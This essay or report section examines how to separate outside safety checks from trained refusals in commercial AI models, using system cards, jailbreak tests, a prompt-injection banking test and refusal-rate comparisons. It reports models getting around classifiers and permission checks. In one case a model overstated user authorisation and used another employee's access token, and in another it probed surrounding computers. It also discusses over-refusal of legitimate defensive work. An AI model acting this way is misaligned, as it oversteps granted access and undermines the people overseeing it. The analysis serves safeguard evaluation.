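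Written policies also omit details. Jing and colleagues encoded their 200 cases as formal rules and facts, and two separate programs reproduced the experts' verdict in 198. In the other two cases, an approval was still active but did not restate who had issued it. The experts and all eight model reviewers inferred the issuer and judged the requests legitimate. The strict encoding produced no verdict, so an engine that denies by default would have blocked both requests. The models' tendency to fill gaps was useful here, but an attacker could exploit it.

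The engine also needs facts that an attacker can't supply. The rules in Yu and colleagues' system use only tool results and the user's messages, never the model's claims. In a banking test with planted instructions, a rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. Without the rule, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. With it, no payments reached the attacker's account. But the rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. And in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an unwanted payment that the rule allowed because the user had paid the recipient before.

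A policy can be translated once and reviewed without time pressure, but each free-text request needs a new translation. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn users' requests for network access into structured policies. The best models made largely different errors, so comparing translations from two models might expose some of those errors.

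When the check comes before generation, a mistranslated message can lead the engine to approve one operation while the assistant attempts another. Suppose a model interprets an employee's message as a request to look up an order. The engine allows the lookup, but the assistant receives the original message and interprets it as a request for a refund, which the engine never checked. As with hidden instructions, the company can prevent this by giving the assistant only the tools for the approved operation, so that the refund fails instead of going through without authorisation.

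## What can be observed in deployed systems

Customers of a commercial assistant can't send the same request with and without the provider's checks, so they can't repeat the experiments that add or remove a check. The nearest substitute is the tests published by some companies that offer one model with different safeguards to different customers, which cover both versions.

### One set of weights, two sets of safeguards

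In June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, and its *System Card* (2026), which reports on their testing, confirms that they share weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI, and attempts to train another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards for Mythos and offers it only to vetted partners. Refusal training can't explain a difference between the two, because they had the same training.

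The cyber check has the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a probe followed by a separate classifier. In most of Anthropic's products, a flagged request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Anthropic gave both versions harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. It tested Fable with the classifiers and the switch to Opus active.

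| | Harmful requests that got harmful help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5, no system prompt** | 2.91% | 0.03% |
| **Fable 5, no system prompt** | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| **Fable 5, with the prompt from Anthropic's app** | 1.49% | 0.49% |

The classifiers made no measurable difference to how often the model gave harmful answers or refused harmless requests. The app's system prompt roughly halved the harmful answers, and refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. Some of that change may be due to Anthropic's classifier settings, which also differ between its app and its API.

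The first two rows do not show that the classifiers do nothing, because the classifiers cover only a few topics and the test also includes requests about violence and other topics they don't cover. When a classifier does flag a request, Opus 4.8 responds instead, and it gives harmful help about as rarely as Mythos does.

The 0.01% figure also doesn't measure false denials by the classifiers. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless question and Opus answers it, the user gets a weaker model than she asked for, but the test records no refusal. Anthropic says it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, so such mistakes were probably common in the sensitive fields.

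### Cyber tests without a matching run

The classifiers should matter most for hacking. Anthropic used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and is scored on how many of 16 milestones it reaches. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 milestones and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that Fable is no more useful than Opus for such work. It therefore published no cyber scores for Fable.

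That conclusion is plausible, but it is an inference. The classifiers flagged an attempt after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300. Fable, the stronger model, might have reached several milestones by then, and Opus would continue from there, so Fable could score higher than Opus alone. Running Fable on the same tasks would settle this.

The 27 turns also show that the check often acts when a task is already well under way. 10a Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack the classifiers, found that the classifiers detected the broader pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together. A check that saw only the first message would have had much less evidence.

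Anthropic also built an automated attacker that tries to get a model to complete short hacking tasks, and can go back and try again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The two Opus models ran with their own, weaker cyber safeguards. Anthropic chose tasks that models of this level can usually do, so it attributes failures to "the refusals or blocks". The result doesn't show whether Fable's classifiers or its trained refusals were responsible, because Fable has different weights from either Opus model and its refusals may be stronger too. Running the same attacker against Mythos would separate the two effects, but Anthropic reports no such run.

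The 5% also overstates how much protection the public gets. An attacker whom Fable blocks can use Opus 4.8 directly, and the automated attacker completed more than half of the tasks with that model. The figure measures how well Anthropic keeps people from using Fable, the stronger model, for hacking.

#### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined both versions. It had early copies of Mythos 5 attempt a simulated attack on a small company's network, which they completed in 6 of 10 attempts. They did not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

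AISI attacked the cyber safeguards on the launch version of Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. AISI calls these results interim and warns that the time its testers needed does not measure how robust Fable is compared with other models.

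The network test shows what the model can do when nothing stops it, and the jailbreaks show that a skilled team can get past the safeguards for short requests. Neither result shows how much protection the classifiers add. To measure that, AISI would have to publish results from the simulated attack with the classifiers on, ideally with testers who are allowed to try the jailbreak.

#### What changed in version 5.1

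Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, again with identical weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Mythos in two ways, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" in the summary but none in the account of the tests. The likeliest explanation is that Anthropic tested the model without the extra safeguards, while vetted customers get a version with some still on. At release, the company had a programme to relax the biology safeguards for verified researchers, and planned to relax the cyber ones later. If this explanation is right, the difference between the published scores of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows the effect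 of removing all the extra safeguards, whereas customer verification removes only some of them.

A third way to reach the model is through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. They can't send Mythos their own requests, so Anthropic relies on this restriction and doesn't need to vet each customer.

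### OpenAI's two ways of loosening a refusal

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without the system-level guardrails that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red also gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further, partly to make it refuse less. OpenAI's technical page *Daybreak Blue* lists Sol as the underlying model, and *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber.

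OpenAI measured how often each version responds to advanced requests, such as one for help in bypassing a login.

| | Standard guardrails | Guardrails loosened for approved users |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| **GPT-5.6-Cyber** | not published | 95.0% |

This is the clearest published comparison of the two kinds of safeguard in a commercial system. Removing the outside check changed the response rate by half a percentage point, while retraining the model changed it by 93 points. Nearly all refusals of these requests therefore came from the model's training. When the requester is an approved defender doing legitimate work, these refusals are false denials, and removing the outside check prevented few of them.

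One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection. Sol refused with the guardrails on and off, and both refusals begin "I can't provide code". A customer who saw only the refusal with the guardrails on might well have blamed them for it.

However, OpenAI created the test to show how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, so it probably chose requests that Sol refuses. The guardrails may make a much bigger difference on milder requests, and OpenAI says they can block legitimate defensive work. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of requests, so the half-point difference could be due to chance.

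The most important figure for judging the guardrails is unpublished. It is the share of requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber would respond to with the standard guardrails on. If that share were only 5%, the guardrails would be very effective but redundant behind Sol, whereas at 90% they would be weak. The results for Sol are compatible with either figure.

### Refusals that depend on the account

Daybreak is an unusual permission check because it determines which models and safeguards a customer gets, and those models and safeguards then determine how each request is handled. OpenAI verifies the customer's identity, asks for legal attestations and monitors use. Its rules allow tests only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. A request to attack a server doesn't show whether the server's owner agreed, so OpenAI relies largely on the customer's word for this rule.

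When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it withheld the model's most advanced cyber abilities from most users. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with full access included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. By late November, according to OpenAI's help pages, organisations generally needed approval for Red to get fewer refusals from Astra, while Blue was enough for several less capable models. Approval takes effect only when the customer switches Daybreak on for the request. Choosing Red doesn't switch the customer to another model.

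Customers can use that switch to run a fairly good experiment. According to OpenAI's instructions for companies, an approved organisation can send a request to GPT-6 Sol with either the Blue setting or the standard one. It could send several hundred legitimate requests once under each setting and count how many more succeed under Blue. The words, the model and the account would stay the same.

Such an experiment would measure the setting's effect, but it wouldn't prove that a check outside the model causes the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the improvements to the model itself. Astra also applies stricter limits when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Two people can therefore send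 identical messages and get different results, even though any refusal comes from the model.

This behaviour follows the same pattern as the two refund requests. Here, something outside the model has to judge that the account is risky, since the weights contain no record of it, and the model then applies a stricter standard that it learned in training. An auditor who saw only the behaviour might attribute it entirely to a policy engine. OpenAI doesn't explain in these documents how the model learns of the flag, or whether Daybreak loosens Astra's refusals by relaxing the classifiers, by making the trained standard less strict, or both.

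#### Scores for the model alone

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later detection of abuse as separate layers. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. OpenAI writes in its system card that it tests jailbreaks without the production safeguards and that classifiers make jailbreaks much harder in practice, but scores for the model alone can't show how much harder.

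A perfect classifier could have stopped at most another 41% of these requests in front of Sol and another 8.5% in front of Astra. Attackers will move on to new jailbreaks, and the classifier may help more against those.

### Error codes and substitute models

Developers who call Claude from their own software see more than users of the app. When a Fable classifier blocks a developer's request, Anthropic returns a reason with a category, so the developer can distinguish the block from a refusal the model wrote. In the app, the same request goes to Opus and the user gets a notice. Some other Anthropic products always switch to Opus and record an event in the session.

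These signals are useful evidence that an outside check exists, but they show little about what it adds, because the code is the same whether or not the model would have refused anyway. Finding out requires running the blocked requests through the model without the check, which the provider can do but an ordinary customer can't.

Switching models can also lead researchers to attribute a response to the wrong model. Suppose Fable receives a question about malware, and a classifier flags it and passes it to Opus. Because Opus writes the reply, a researcher who saved only the text would record a trained refusal by Fable if Opus refused, and compliance by Fable if Opus answered. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, notes that customers can also set Fable to refuse flagged requests outright. This setting alone could lead two studies of the same product to report different refusal rates.

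OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra shows the same inconsistency. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be asked to review the action. For developers using the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor can interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A tester who counted every stopped task as a refusal would mistake the monitor's errors for caution by the model.

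#### Safeguards that leave no signal

The absence of a code doesn't show that no intervention occurred. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its system card described a safeguard, hidden from users, against helping rival AI developers. According to the original wording, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to limit the model's usefulness for such work by methods including changing the prompt and using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. After strong objections, the company dropped the plan within 48 hours. The card's list of changes confirms that such requests now go to Opus, as do requests flagged by the other classifiers.

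Under the first plan, a researcher would have received a worse answer with no refusal or notice, and would probably have concluded that Fable was bad at the task. Every count of false permits and false denials so far has depended on somebody being able to tell whether the system refused, which the researcher could not have done here. Outsiders knew what to look for only because of Anthropic's disclosure.

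### The same weights at home and in the provider's app

With an open-weight model, unlike Claude or GPT, a researcher can compare the developer's app with a copy on her own computer, where the developer cannot run any check. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its main models and also serves them in its own app, so she can put the same questions to both.

If the local copy of the model refuses a question, its refusal training is enough to explain a refusal in the app, though the app may also have a filter that would have blocked the question. If the local copy answers and the app refuses, something in the hosted service caused the difference. This could be a content check or a system prompt, since the researcher doesn't know what text the company puts before her message. A refusal that replaces a half-written answer is better evidence of a separate component, but that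 component is probably an output filter, so the refusal isn't evidence for or against a check before generation.

The local copy can also mislead. The company may have updated the hosted model since it published the weights, and people often compress a large model to fit their own hardware, which can change its answers. Small differences in formatting also matter, as Zhao and colleagues found when they removed Llama 3's formatting tokens. A researcher who left out those tokens when running the local copy could attribute many of the app's refusals to a filter that didn't exist.

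She can rule out much of this by giving the local copy a plausible system prompt, following the developer's published format exactly, and repeating each question several times. The effect of the unknown system prompt is the hardest to rule out.

### What the developer's own records can show

A developer can run a check in observation-only mode, much like the shadow deployment that Cunningham and colleagues used. This gives the developer both the check's verdict and the model's behaviour for the same request, so they can directly calculate how much the check would add to the model's own refusals.

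OpenAI used this mode to test whether its models would attack the computers around them when a hacking task was too hard. In a simulated benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those computers in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't say how many of Sol's attempts the safeguards would have stopped, but an auditor with access to the records could presumably work it out.

Internal records can also show failures that a count of refusals would not include. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic says these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

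In a test of Mythos 5, the model had to submit a code change, but security rules blocked the tool it needed. It found another employee's access token, noted in its reasoning that using the token was ethically questionable, and used it anyway. Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified every user, and the model broke that assumption by using someone else's token. A permission check would have recorded an ordinary approval, because the token was valid and belonged to a real employee.
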